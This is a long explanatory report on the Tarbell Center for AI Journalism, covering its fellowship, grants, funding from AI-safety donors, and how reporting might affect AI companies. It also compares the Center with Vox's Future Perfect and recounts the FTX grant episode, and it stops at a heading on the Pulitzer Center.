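# AI Journalism as a Career in AI Safety: The Tarbell Center and Its Fellowship

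## What the Tarbell Center is and how its fellowship and grants work

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit in San Francisco that pays for reporting on artificial intelligence. It trains journalists in how the technology works, covers their pay while they report for established news organisations, gives grants to freelancers and newsrooms, and runs its own publication, *Transformer*. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, founded it in 2022. Since then it has received about $26 million, nearly nine-tenths of it from a single grantmaker.

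Most of that money comes from donors interested in AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. In a 2025 appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center listed AI-assisted bioterrorism, systems that escape human control, and mass unemployment as possible harms. It thought advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years. Many of the donors also have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its members also support global health and animal welfare, but many now put risks from advanced AI first.

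News organisations are short of money. More than 3,000 community news outlets have disappeared in the United States since 2015, according to Ohio University's *2026 Kiplinger Fellows Announced* (2026). Tarbell mostly works with large outlets, but those cut staff too. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a reporter whose salary Tarbell pays, as the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out. In its appeal to donors, Tarbell argued that thinly staffed newsrooms neglect expensive investigations, and that even good technology desks tend to cover product releases and funding deals ahead of slower developments. Tarbell offers editors an extra reporter, already trained in the subject, whose salary costs the newsroom nothing.

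### Origins

Crosson started Tarbell after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator for new charities. He had earlier co-founded Talos Network and Training for Good, and the fellowship began at Training for Good. When Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that is now Tarbell's largest donor, first backed the fellowship, it gave $575,000 to Training for Good. The grant also helped with that organisation's general running costs and let one fellow stay on for longer. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under its work to build up the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks, which suggests that this goal was part of why it funded a journalism fellowship.

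The first fellows began in 2023. The Tarbell Center is presumably named after Ida Tarbell, an American journalist born in 1857. *Remembering Ida Tarbell* (Americans Who Tell the Truth, 2021) recounts how her 19-part series in *McClure's* magazine exposed the business practices of the Standard Oil Company, one of the most powerful companies of her time. The name fits an organisation that lists the scrutiny of AI companies among its main aims.

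In its early rounds, the fellowship looked for people who already understood AI and might make good journalists, with newsroom experience desirable but optional. It has since shifted towards experienced professionals. It now invites applications from both journalists and subject-matter experts, and reserves its best-paid places for people with at least seven years of professional experience.

### How the fellowship works

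A fellowship lasts a year, with roughly three months of training and then nine months in a newsroom. Applications for the 2027–28 round opened on 28 September 2026 and closed on 22 November. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists a work test in December and January, followed by interviews with Tarbell in January and February. Candidates who pass then meet the newsrooms in February and March, and selection ends in late March.

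The order of those interviews affects how much influence Tarbell has. Editors can interview candidates before choosing one, but they meet only people Tarbell has already judged suitable.

Training starts on 7 June 2027 with a full-time remote course in AI and journalism fundamentals, which runs until 6 August. The course has its own curriculum, guest lectures and graded assignments. Fellows in the 2024 round took an eight-week course that needed only about ten hours a week, so they could do it alongside a job. After the course, fellows gather for a week of talks, workshops and networking, provisionally from 16 to 20 August. Tarbell pays for their travel and accommodation.

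The placement runs for nine months, from September 2027 to May 2028. The fellow reports for the host newsroom under its editors, and the stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's. Tarbell funds the salary and, by its own rule, has no say in what the fellow writes. A placement can continue for another year. Tarbell has paid for such extensions in the past, so a fellow may spend nearly two years at an outlet without the outlet paying their salary.

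The fellowship is a full-time job, and Tarbell tells applicants not to combine it with a graduate degree or another training programme. Fellows also generally need the right to work where the partner newsrooms are, in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong. Tarbell would like to sponsor visas but warns that it seldom does, and that the newsroom has to agree. In September 2026 the American partners were in New York, Washington, Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the rest were in London and Hong Kong. A reporter without the right to work in one of these places has little chance of a placement, but the reporting grants described below are open to journalists anywhere.

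Fellows' pay has risen quickly. The Tarbell Center offered up to $50,000 in 2024. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* on the trade site Talking Biz News, reported a range of $60,000 to $80,000 for the 2026 round, with more for senior fellows. The top of the ordinary range for 2027–28 is $120,000. Pay within that range depends on experience and the cost of living in the city of the placement.

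| Round | Pay for fellows | Pay for senior fellows | Fellows | Some host or partner newsrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $50,000 | No separate rate | 7 | *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review*, The Information |
| 2025–26 | Up to $50,000 in the call; up to $70,000 by September 2025 | No separate rate | 16 | Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, NBC News |
| 2026–27 | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 | 20 planned | Partners in autumn 2026: NPR, CBS News, *Science*, *Fortune* |
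| 2027–28 | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 | Selection ends March 2027 | Newsroom interviews in February and March 2027 |

The cohort sizes for 2024 and 2025 come from the Washington Examiner. The 20 for 2026 is a target that Tarbell set in 2025, and the number who started in June 2026 may differ. In an advert for a *Program Director, Fellowship*, the Tarbell Center wrote of choosing 20 people from more than 1,600 applicants. In another copy of the advert, it asked the new director to expand the programme from 15 fellows a year to more than 30 within the first year, on a budget of at least $3.5 million. Because the two starting figures don't match, the fellowship probably had between 15 and 20 places a year when Tarbell decided to double it.

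Tarbell also changed the requirements for senior fellows. For 2026 it asked for five years of experience in journalism or AI, and for 2027–28 it asks for seven years of professional experience and a strong record. So part of the rise in senior pay goes to more experienced fellows.

The list of newsrooms has also widened. Early fellows went mostly to magazines and specialist technology outlets. The partners whose logos Tarbell displayed in autumn 2026 included broadcasters (CBS News, CNBC and NPR), general and regional newspapers (*USA Today* and *The Seattle Times*), science magazines, the technology site TechCrunch, and smaller publications such as The Wire China and Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital. A partner is an outlet willing to consider a fellow, so it may not have one at any given time.

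### Grants, residencies and *Transformer*

Reporting grants are for journalists who need money for a particular story or project and have somewhere to publish it. In the round that closed in July 2026 applicants could ask for between $1,000 and $20,000, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*. The ceiling had been $15,000 a year earlier. Both freelancers and staff reporters could apply, from any country, and the money could go on any cost of reporting, including the journalist's own time. Tarbell asked for work in six areas:

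- accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- the use of AI by governments and militaries
- effects on jobs
- developments in China

By September 2025 these grants had supported more than 25 projects. These included *MIT Technology Review*'s series on AI and energy, an article in *Le Monde* on how to test whether AI models are safe, and an investigation published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and *Politico* into the British ambitions of Anduril, an American maker of AI weapons. A panel of working journalists judges the applications. Creative Writing News listed five judges for one round, including Timothy B. Lee, who edits the newsletter Understanding AI; Sharon Weinberger of *The Wall Street Journal*; and Casey Newton, the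 founder of the technology newsletter Platformer.

Tarbell has also offered a small number of residencies, which pay established writers to spend months on AI without a newsroom's daily demands. Nathaniel Popper, formerly a technology correspondent at *The New York Times*, studied AI for six months during a 2024 residency and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, previously the China editor of Rest of World, used a 2025 residency to report on AI in China. Tarbell hoped to support eight residents a year by 2027, for six to twelve months each.

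*Transformer* grew out of a residency too. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, arrived as a resident in 2024 and stayed to build a publication for decision-makers in government and industry about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale. It had just over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, when Tarbell set a goal of more than 40,000 subscribers and a staff of five. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* describes it as a Tarbell project whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The editors state some core views about AI and invite disagreement on other questions. *Transformer* differs from the rest of Tarbell's work because Hashim and his colleagues work for Tarbell itself, whereas a fellow at Bloomberg answers to Bloomberg's editors. Hashim was also on the panel of judges listed by Creative Writing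 News.

The biggest change came in October 2026. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026), published on Semafor, first reported that Tarbell would start giving institutional grants, which are large sums for a newsroom, team or series. Tarbell intends to give at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year before the report, it had planned only a $500,000 pilot.

The money can pay for a new reporting team or investigative unit at an existing outlet, for a section devoted to AI, or for a new venture. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the fund's priorities. Several are the same as those for reporting grants: frontier AI companies, policy (in the United States, Britain and the European Union), explainers, China and the labour market. The others are investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, reporting on incidents in which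 AI goes wrong, and AI's transformative potential. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026.

NPR, the American public radio network, is involved in both of the first grants. Its Power and Influence team receives $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics and money. Another $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Newton and Kevin Roose, former co-hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork*, launched in partnership with NPR. Newton had judged applications for Tarbell's small grants before Tarbell gave his show one of its first large grants. Roose told Semafor that Newton had also worked with Tarbell through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions.

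These two grants total $730,000, about 7% of the promised amount. Most future grants should fall between $50,000 and $500,000, though Tarbell may make some of several million, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Semafor story. If every grant were $500,000, the fund would reach only 20 recipients. Grants of this size can support a small team for a year or more, so a newsroom that accepts one depends more on Tarbell's goodwill than a freelancer who gets $5,000 for travel.

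Abu-Fadel also puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. That is hard to reconcile with Tarbell's 2025 statement to donors that it expected to distribute at least $350,000 in reporting grants that year and twice its usual amount in 2026. Either spending fell well short of the plan or the $400,000 covers only some of the grants. The figure certainly excludes the fellows' salaries, since 16 people at even $50,000 each would cost $800,000.

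### Where the money comes from

Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is among the biggest funders of both AI safety and effective altruism. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page, part of a database of AI safety grants called Trace, lists five grants from Coefficient Giving totaling $23.1 million. That is 89% of the $25,993,457 that Trace records for Tarbell from 2022 to 2026.

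Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, has given another $2.11 million. His most recent gift, $807,000 in September 2026, came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to him and other donors. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community, gave $593,334. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave $150,000. The other seven of Trace's 11 funders are individuals and one couple, and all seven together gave less than $40,000.

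In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 that six of those small donors had given through Manifund, a site where people fund charitable projects. Tarbell objected to Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Manifund also runs Trace, which still included the returned gifts in October. Without them, the total is just under $26 million.

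Trace's count also leaves out several donors listed in Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry, including the Casey & Family Foundation, the Newman Family Charitable Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Some have no obvious tie to AI safety, so Tarbell's support is a little broader than Trace suggests, although gifts of that size could hardly change the 89% figure much.

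Other published totals are lower, mostly because they are older or vaguer. In a job advert apparently written before the institutional fund opened, the Tarbell Center said it had raised about $20 million since 2023. Tallinn's September gift explains part of the gap, and later grants from Coefficient Giving could explain the rest. The Washington Examiner, writing before Tallinn's latest donation, gave only a range of $100,000 to $1 million for each of the gifts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

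The same grant can be listed at two different amounts. The award to Training for Good was originally $575,000, but Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* entry lists it at $999,000 and notes a revision in February 2025. Some of the money went to Training for Good's own costs, so the whole sum shouldn't be counted as Tarbell's. The $26 million figure is best treated as a good estimate of what donors have committed, with an error of perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars from cases like this one.

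Tarbell plans to spend much faster than it has so far. In the same job advert, it projected a budget of $14 million by 2027, up from $4 million in 2025. In another, it planned to double its staff to more than 30 within two years. Contributions since 2022 from donors other than Coefficient Giving, as reported by Trace, would cover less than three months of the 2027 budget.

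## How reporting is supposed to make AI safer, and whether it is a good career

### From a published story to a safer company

A story can reduce AI risk only through other people, because reporters don't build AI models or write the laws that govern them. A reporter has to discover something or explain something few people understand. An outlet has to publish it, and officials, company staff or the public have to notice. Then a company or government has to do something it would not otherwise have done. If any step fails, the story does not make AI safer, and the last step is the hardest to check.

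In its 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center described four ways reporting could make AI safer. One is by holding frontier AI companies to their published safety policies, which set out the tests and precautions the companies promise as their models become more dangerous. Tarbell hopes reporters can do this where no law enforces the promises. But a reporter usually needs an insider's help to learn of a breach, and the promise has to be specific enough for the breach to be obvious. Even then, the company can wait out a week of bad press or rewrite the policy.

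Tarbell also wants journalists to investigate lobbying. It mentions SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, and Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry's interests in elections. Exposing a lobbying campaign helps only if voters or legislators mind. Legislators often already know who is lobbying them, and an investigation that takes months may come out after the vote.

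Tarbell also argues that reporters who understand AI will recognise "warning shots" and convey how urgent they are. These are early incidents that show how a more capable system might do serious harm. But reporters could mistake an insignificant lab result for a warning, or dismiss a real one. Another risk is that coverage of impressive AI systems could encourage an arms race, a worry mentioned in 80,000 Hours' *Journalism*, a guide from a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism.

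The last and broadest route is informing policymakers and company employees so that they make better decisions. An article may not need many readers to do this. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that her median story drew 15,000 to 20,000 readers, and that even 2,000 could be worthwhile if the right person was among them. Several policy advocates have also told 80,000 Hours that clear mainstream articles help them show policymakers why an issue matters. This effect on decisions is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because officials also hear from advisers, lobbyists and one another.

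There is little systematic evidence about the impact of journalism in general. 80,000 Hours looked for studies and found only a white paper on the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, so its guide relies on individual cases. Years of coverage of surprise medical bills seem to have helped bring about a US law restricting them. Reporting on the spending of Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, led to his resignation, but it may have changed little else because his successor had similar views. The guide also includes a case of serious harm, in which the Bush administration used a 2002 *New York Times* story about Iraq's supposed nuclear programme to argue for war.

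Tarbell's main goal for 2030 is to support 10,000 high-quality AI stories at major outlets. Stories are much easier to count than their effects are to measure, but reaching the goal would be little evidence that AI had become safer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

One case shows the whole chain in unusual detail. On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. The agreements barred people from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed, according to Piper's reporting as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to Quartz, documents leaked to Vox showed that OpenAI had told departing workers it would revoke shares they had already received as pay if they didn't sign. A former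 employee who knew of a safety problem could therefore lose a great deal of money by talking about it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Staff kept up the pressure, and on 22 May executives answered questions about the contract at a company meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). A day later, OpenAI began to release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit contract.

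The release came six days after the story, but that doesn't settle whether the story caused it. Windows Central quotes a leaked memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI might have corrected its paperwork for future leavers without the Vox story. It is much less clear that it would have freed people who had already signed, or done so that week. Piper's reporting most likely sped up the correction for future leavers, and it was probably a large part of why OpenAI freed the people who had already signed.

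The effect on safety is less direct, and nobody can say how much safer OpenAI's models became. Soon afterwards, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of putting growth first and using restrictive exit agreements to silence people, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. Release from the agreements made it easier for other former employees to speak, which should help anyone trying to hold OpenAI to its promises.

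The case suggests that journalism can change a company's behaviour, but it isn't evidence for Tarbell in particular. Piper had worked for at least five years at Future Perfect, a Vox section that began with philanthropic money. A fellow on a nine-month placement has far less time to become someone worried employees call.

No Tarbell-funded story from 2025 or 2026 has a consequence as well documented as this, at least on the public record. Tarbell's appeal to donors lists the stories it paid for and where they ran, but not what changed because of them. The closest candidate is from NBC News, which had a Tarbell-funded reporter at the time. In December 2025 the network tested AI-powered toys and found that some talked about sex or repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. NBC News' *Senators demand answers on AI toys from leading manufacturers* reports that two US senators wrote to six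 toy makers a week later. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, confirms that the letter asked about safeguards against sexual and violent content.

One of the companies, Miko, had also left thousands of its toys' replies to children publicly accessible, and took the data down after receiving a letter from the senators, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. It is unclear whether Tarbell funded any of the toy reporting. The episode also concerns children's safety and privacy, which matter in their own right but differ from the loss of control over AI that worries many of Tarbell's donors.

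### The debate over media careers

Much of the argument about whether people worried about AI should become journalists has taken place on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main public discussion site. In a call for its 2024 round, the Tarbell Fellowship argued that people who want to reduce AI risk neglect journalism and that many more of them should consider it. In the same post, it reported over 950 applications for the seven places in its first round. People motivated by AI risk could still be neglecting journalism, since many applicants may have been journalists looking for paid work. Two years later, the Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* no longer included the claim of neglect, but it repeated the hope that journalists would lead public debate and hold AI companies accountable.

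That later call links to a longer Forum post, *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (sawyer, 2025), in which Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, defends the choice to work mostly with established, text-based news outlets. Bernath argues that people rarely witness important events themselves, and that companies and governments publish statements that suit their own interests, so most people depend on professional reporters to establish what happened. Podcasters and video makers do too, even when they disagree with a newspaper about what an event means. Bernath limits this claim to specific events and doesn't extend it to opinion pieces or to an outlet's choice of what to cover.

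Bernath also warns that Tarbell's work may frustrate people who want to campaign, and advises anyone who thrives as a vocal advocate and dislikes "enforced neutrality on contentious topics" to work elsewhere. The advice was for prospective staff, but it applies at least as much to fellows, who answer to a newsroom's editors. Bernath adds that editors are much keener on ordinary AI stories than on ones about human extinction, so Tarbell funds a lot of reporting on related subjects. This considerably weakens the case for the job for someone interested only in catastrophic risk. Tarbell would reply that a reporter needs range and credibility before a big safety story arrives.

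Other people in the movement would rather put the money into video. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure what donors get for it. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar. They start with the minutes people spend watching, then multiply by three scores:

- audience quality, which is 1 for a random person and higher for someone more influential
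- fidelity, meaning how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles
- alignment, from −1 to 1, for how closely the message matches the one the donor wants to spread

By this measure, good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advert would produce about 24, and ordinary YouTube adverts about 8 before any adjustment.

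The scores are subjective, and even the basic data are disputed. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, replied that the analysis had undercounted the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated their cost. His corrections raised the result from 18 to 389. Marcus Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but defended the cost figure because it included Trazzi's unpaid work. The ranking of channels deserves little confidence when two informed people can differ by a factor of more than 20 about one creator. Mox, a San Francisco coworking space, nevertheless used a similar figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for a paid three-month fellowship for 20 video creators.

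Abramovitch planned to extend the method to articles. The following estimate for a Tarbell fellow is very rough and uses invented but moderate assumptions. If the fellow publishes 100 stories, each with 17,500 readers (the middle of Piper's range) who spend one minute on it, the total is 1.75 million minutes. On a salary of $75,000, and ignoring the cost of training, that is about 23 minutes per dollar. To match a good YouTube channel, the overall quality adjustment would have to be between 6 and 13.

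That isn't absurd, since Abramovitch scored Miles's audience at 12, and readers of Bloomberg or *Politico* include many officials and executives. But many of the 100 stories would have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The measure also leaves out what a reporter does best, which is to uncover facts. Piper's story mattered because it revealed a fact that OpenAI's own staff then acted on, which had little to do with how many minutes people spent reading it.

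80,000 Hours rates journalism "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", meaning it could be the best option for a few people who are especially suited to it. The organization is keen on credible science and technology reporters, but thinks people with technical skills relevant to a major problem can probably do more good outside journalism. It recommends the work to fast writers who can cope with constant deadlines and an uncertain job market. Journalism skills also carry over to communications, research, policy and advocacy, so a few years in a newsroom could still be useful if the career doesn't work out.

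Parts of this advice are out of date. The guide still describes the fellowship as a Training for Good programme and quotes a 2021 median American salary of $48,370, well below what Tarbell now pays. Its point about autonomy is less dated. New reporters mostly write what editors assign, and often need several years before they can choose their own subjects. That delay is a drawback if advanced AI arrives soon. Tarbell's shortest estimate in 2025 was five years, which would leave a new fellow little time to become influential. In the introduction to a May 2026 interview about 80,000 Hours' newer career advice, Qureshi argues that fast AI progress makes the remaining hours of a career matter more than ever. 80,000 Hours also produces videos itself, and spent about $126,000, including staff time, on one production for its channel AI in Context.

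### What has become of the fellows

Tarbell's main outcome figure is that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets by September 2025. It gave no total for the alumni, but it reported 25 early-career placements. If all the alumni come from those placements, the 42% must be five people out of 12, eight out of 19, or ten out of 24. In the smallest case, one more person getting a job would have raised the rate to 50%.

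Some of the other alumni freelanced, stayed at their host newsroom on Tarbell's money, or took jobs outside journalism that Tarbell considers useful. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many alumni would have found such jobs without the fellowship. Tarbell picks people with strong writing and relevant experience, whom newsrooms might have hired anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, but Tarbell has not published one.

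The best testimony on the quality of the fellows' reporting comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Several fellows had interviewed him. In a 2025 comment that Manifund reproduces, he said they were often less experienced than other reporters but had read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. Hobbhahn knew the work well enough to spot mistakes, so his comment supports the claim that Tarbell's training improves accuracy. But it is one expert's impression of a few reporters, and he wrote it to explain why he was recommending a $10,000 donation.

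Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less sure. In a November 2025 review of nonprofits, he doubted whether AI journalism needed more investment, or whether people who wanted to do it needed fellowships, since he never ran short of technology reporting to read. But he thought a modest sum could help a reporter get started, and would have been happy for Tarbell to receive more. His doubt is about the value of additional money, because one more reporter adds less to a field of hundreds than to a field of a dozen, unless the new reporter covers something the others miss.

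Abramovitch, co-author of the YouTube estimate, gave Tarbell $7,500 and praised its work, but worried that it wanted to grow very fast and had not been especially cost-effective. He admitted he hadn't done many calculations. Tarbell has since become much more ambitious, with the $10 million institutional fund that Tani reported and a plan to more than triple its 2025 budget by 2027. It hasn't published evidence on outcomes that would address his concern about cost-effectiveness.

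### The odds for an applicant

Bernath expected the fellowship's staff to vet more than 2,000 applications. With 16 to 20 places, the average applicant would have a 1% chance or slightly less. If 42% of fellows then got jobs at leading outlets, that would be about four of every 1,000 applicants. Other journalism programmes are nearly as selective. The Allbritton Journalism Institute (2026), for example, chose 12 fellows from more than 600 applicants, or about 2%, for its two-year programme in Washington.

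The figure of four in 1,000 is a poor guide to whether a particular person should apply, because a reporter with good clippings and a good knowledge of AI has a much better chance than average. Tarbell's plan for more than 30 places a year would also raise the odds if applications stayed level. But the figure can overstate what the fellowship adds, because some successful applicants would have got the same job without Tarbell.

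Tarbell estimated in its 2024 call for applications that the form took about an hour for someone with a CV and writing samples ready. An hour is little time to spend for a 1% chance of a year's paid reporting, though candidates who get further must also spend time on a work test and interviews. Moving city or leaving a good job in the hope of a place would make much less sense.

People who don't get a fellowship can still start a career in journalism. 80,000 Hours suggests that they write a blog first, then pitch to small or local publications, and specialize in a subject so that editors come to rely on them for it. It also cites the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely, who advises against sending full drafts because editors usually want to shape a piece before the reporter writes it.

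Grants for single stories are also available, but mostly to people with some experience. According to *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026), Tarbell's reporting grants are for experienced journalists. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network* offers AI reporting grants year-round, as well as courses on covering AI for reporters on any beat. A beginner would probably do best to take a course, publish a few pieces, and apply to Tarbell again with better samples.

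## Other ways of funding AI reporting: Vox's Future Perfect, the Pulitzer Center and AI companies

Tarbell is one of several outside funders of AI journalism, and the others work differently. At Vox, an American news site, donors help pay for Future Perfect, a permanent section that Vox's own staff run. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting on neglected subjects, pays for individual investigations. AI companies mostly help newsrooms use AI. The questions to ask of each are who pays, who chooses the subject, who edits, and what readers learn about the funding.

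### Future Perfect

Vox launched Future Perfect on 15 October 2018 to cover the world from the perspective of effective altruism. Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent, led it with the policy editor Elbert Ventura. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months to get it started, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Matthews told Nieman Lab that the idea came from a sense that traditional news sections neglected important subjects, such as animal welfare. The first articles included an interview with Bill Gates and a piece on epidemics by Ron Klain, who had coordinated the Obama administration's response to Ebola.

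Vox's staff choose and edit the stories. The introduction to a 2019 80,000 Hours interview, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, described the section as having "very little editorial direction". But its writers were close to the effective altruism movement. In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the section's first year, Piper recalled hearing rumours of the project at an effective altruism conference, where Matthews was telling people about the Rockefeller grant. On launch day Piper announced the section on the EA Forum, in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect*. Piper also worried in the post that the movement might grow too fast for its career advice to keep up, a concern more typical of a member than of a reporter covering the movement.

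Rockefeller's support ended in 2019. The EA Forum entry *Future Perfect* lists three later major donors to the section: James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020–21) and the BEMC Foundation (2021–23). McClave was an early investor in Anthropic and helps run a private foundation that has given the section millions of dollars, according to Sumability's *Biden-Backing Couple in AI and Crypto Donate Millions*, an automated summary of a news report. If the summary is accurate, an investor in a frontier AI company has been among the main funders of a section that covers such companies. A reader of an article about Anthropic would want to know this, though it isn't evidence of slanted coverage.

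Vox still takes grants from foundations and individuals, alongside income from advertising and membership. In 2025, Vox announced that the Outrider Foundation would fund Joshua Keating, a senior correspondent, to report on AI and nuclear weapons. Axios' *Vox Media sells podcast biz, some publishing brands* (2026) reported in May that James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems was buying part of Vox Media. Lupa Systems has since completed the purchase and now owns Vox. It can close a section like Future Perfect even if donors keep the section affordable.

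In its ethics guidelines, Vox (2026) promises to tell readers when it writes about a company that currently funds it through a grant or investment. The rule doesn't mention former funders or stories about a subject that a funder cares about. For example, if a donor who worries about the dangers of advanced AI helps pay for the section, the rule doesn't require Vox to disclose this in an article about those dangers. Editors can disclose other conflicts of interest where they think it appropriate.

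The section has increasingly covered AI. By November 2025 it covered the existential risks and the benefits of AI, according to Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025). Piper's investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements also came from the section.

Two of Future Perfect's senior journalists have since gone to work for Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest donor. Matthews joined in December 2025 and works on grants for economic growth and scientific progress. Bryan Walsh, whose subjects at Vox included AI, followed in August 2026 as a senior editor and writer (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*). Coefficient Giving isn't among the major donors in the Forum's list, and nothing suggests that either man wrote with a future job in mind. But reporters on this beat may know that a large grantmaker hires people like them, which gives editors a reason to watch how they cover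 the grantmaker.

### The FTX grant

In August 2022 Future Perfect received $200,000 from Building a Stronger Future, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. The grant was for a reporting project on technological and innovation bottlenecks to human progress. Building a Stronger Future was the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his brother Gabe. Sam Bankman-Fried was among effective altruism's most prominent donors and had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at $22 billion or more.

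FTX collapsed that November, with billions of dollars in customer deposits apparently gone, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud in December. Vox, which had already spent $14,000 of the grant, paused the project. A spokesperson told CNN that Future Perfect would give the remaining $186,000 to a restitution fund if one was set up, according to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got*.

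The section then covered its former donor harshly. Piper had interviewed Bankman-Fried that summer for a profile, and she messaged him on 13 November, after the collapse. He unexpectedly replied, and the exchange became Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*. Piper wanted to know what he believed about right and wrong, behind the public relations and charitable giving. The EA Forum post *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* called the result "crazy" and took it as a sign that he had lied in many earlier interviews.

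In December Matthews went further, in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). He blamed "profound philosophical errors" for making the collapse possible, criticising both the donor and the movement on which he had built the section. These articles show that the grant didn't protect Bankman-Fried from criticism once he was in trouble. They are weaker evidence that Vox would have criticised him in the months before, when doing so could still have cost it money. A tough article about FTX in September 2022 would have been a much better test.

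Other newsrooms stood to lose more money. ProPublica (2022) had expected $5 million over three years from the same foundation. It decided to return the $1.6 million it had received and said it would use other money to continue its work on pandemic preparedness and biological threats. The Intercept had received $500,000 of a promised $3.25 million from Bankman-Fried, according to Reason. Together, the two outlets had still been expecting $6.15 million. Fortune (2022) described recipients rushing to fill gaps in their budgets.

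No evidence has emerged that Bankman-Fried told any of these outlets what to write, but a donor can still influence coverage by choosing what to pay for. ProPublica's work on pandemics matched one of Bankman-Fried's main interests, and he called pandemics his next big risk in July 2022, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. ProPublica might have done the same work with someone else's money, but a donor with other interests would probably have funded something else.

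A newsroom could also have turned the money down. Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million that the FTX Future Fund, another of Bankman-Fried's charities, had offered it in July 2022. It was still vetting the offer when it declined, and it didn't say whether it had found any problems, so it may have been lucky as well as careful.

The main lesson for AI journalism is the risk of depending on one donor. Future Perfect had several funders and lost one project, whereas Tarbell, which pays people's salaries, gets nearly nine-tenths of its money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is much more established than Bankman-Fried's foundation was, and there is no sign of fraud. But a fall in the donors' wealth or a change in their priorities could still leave Tarbell unable to pay for all its placements.

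### The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network

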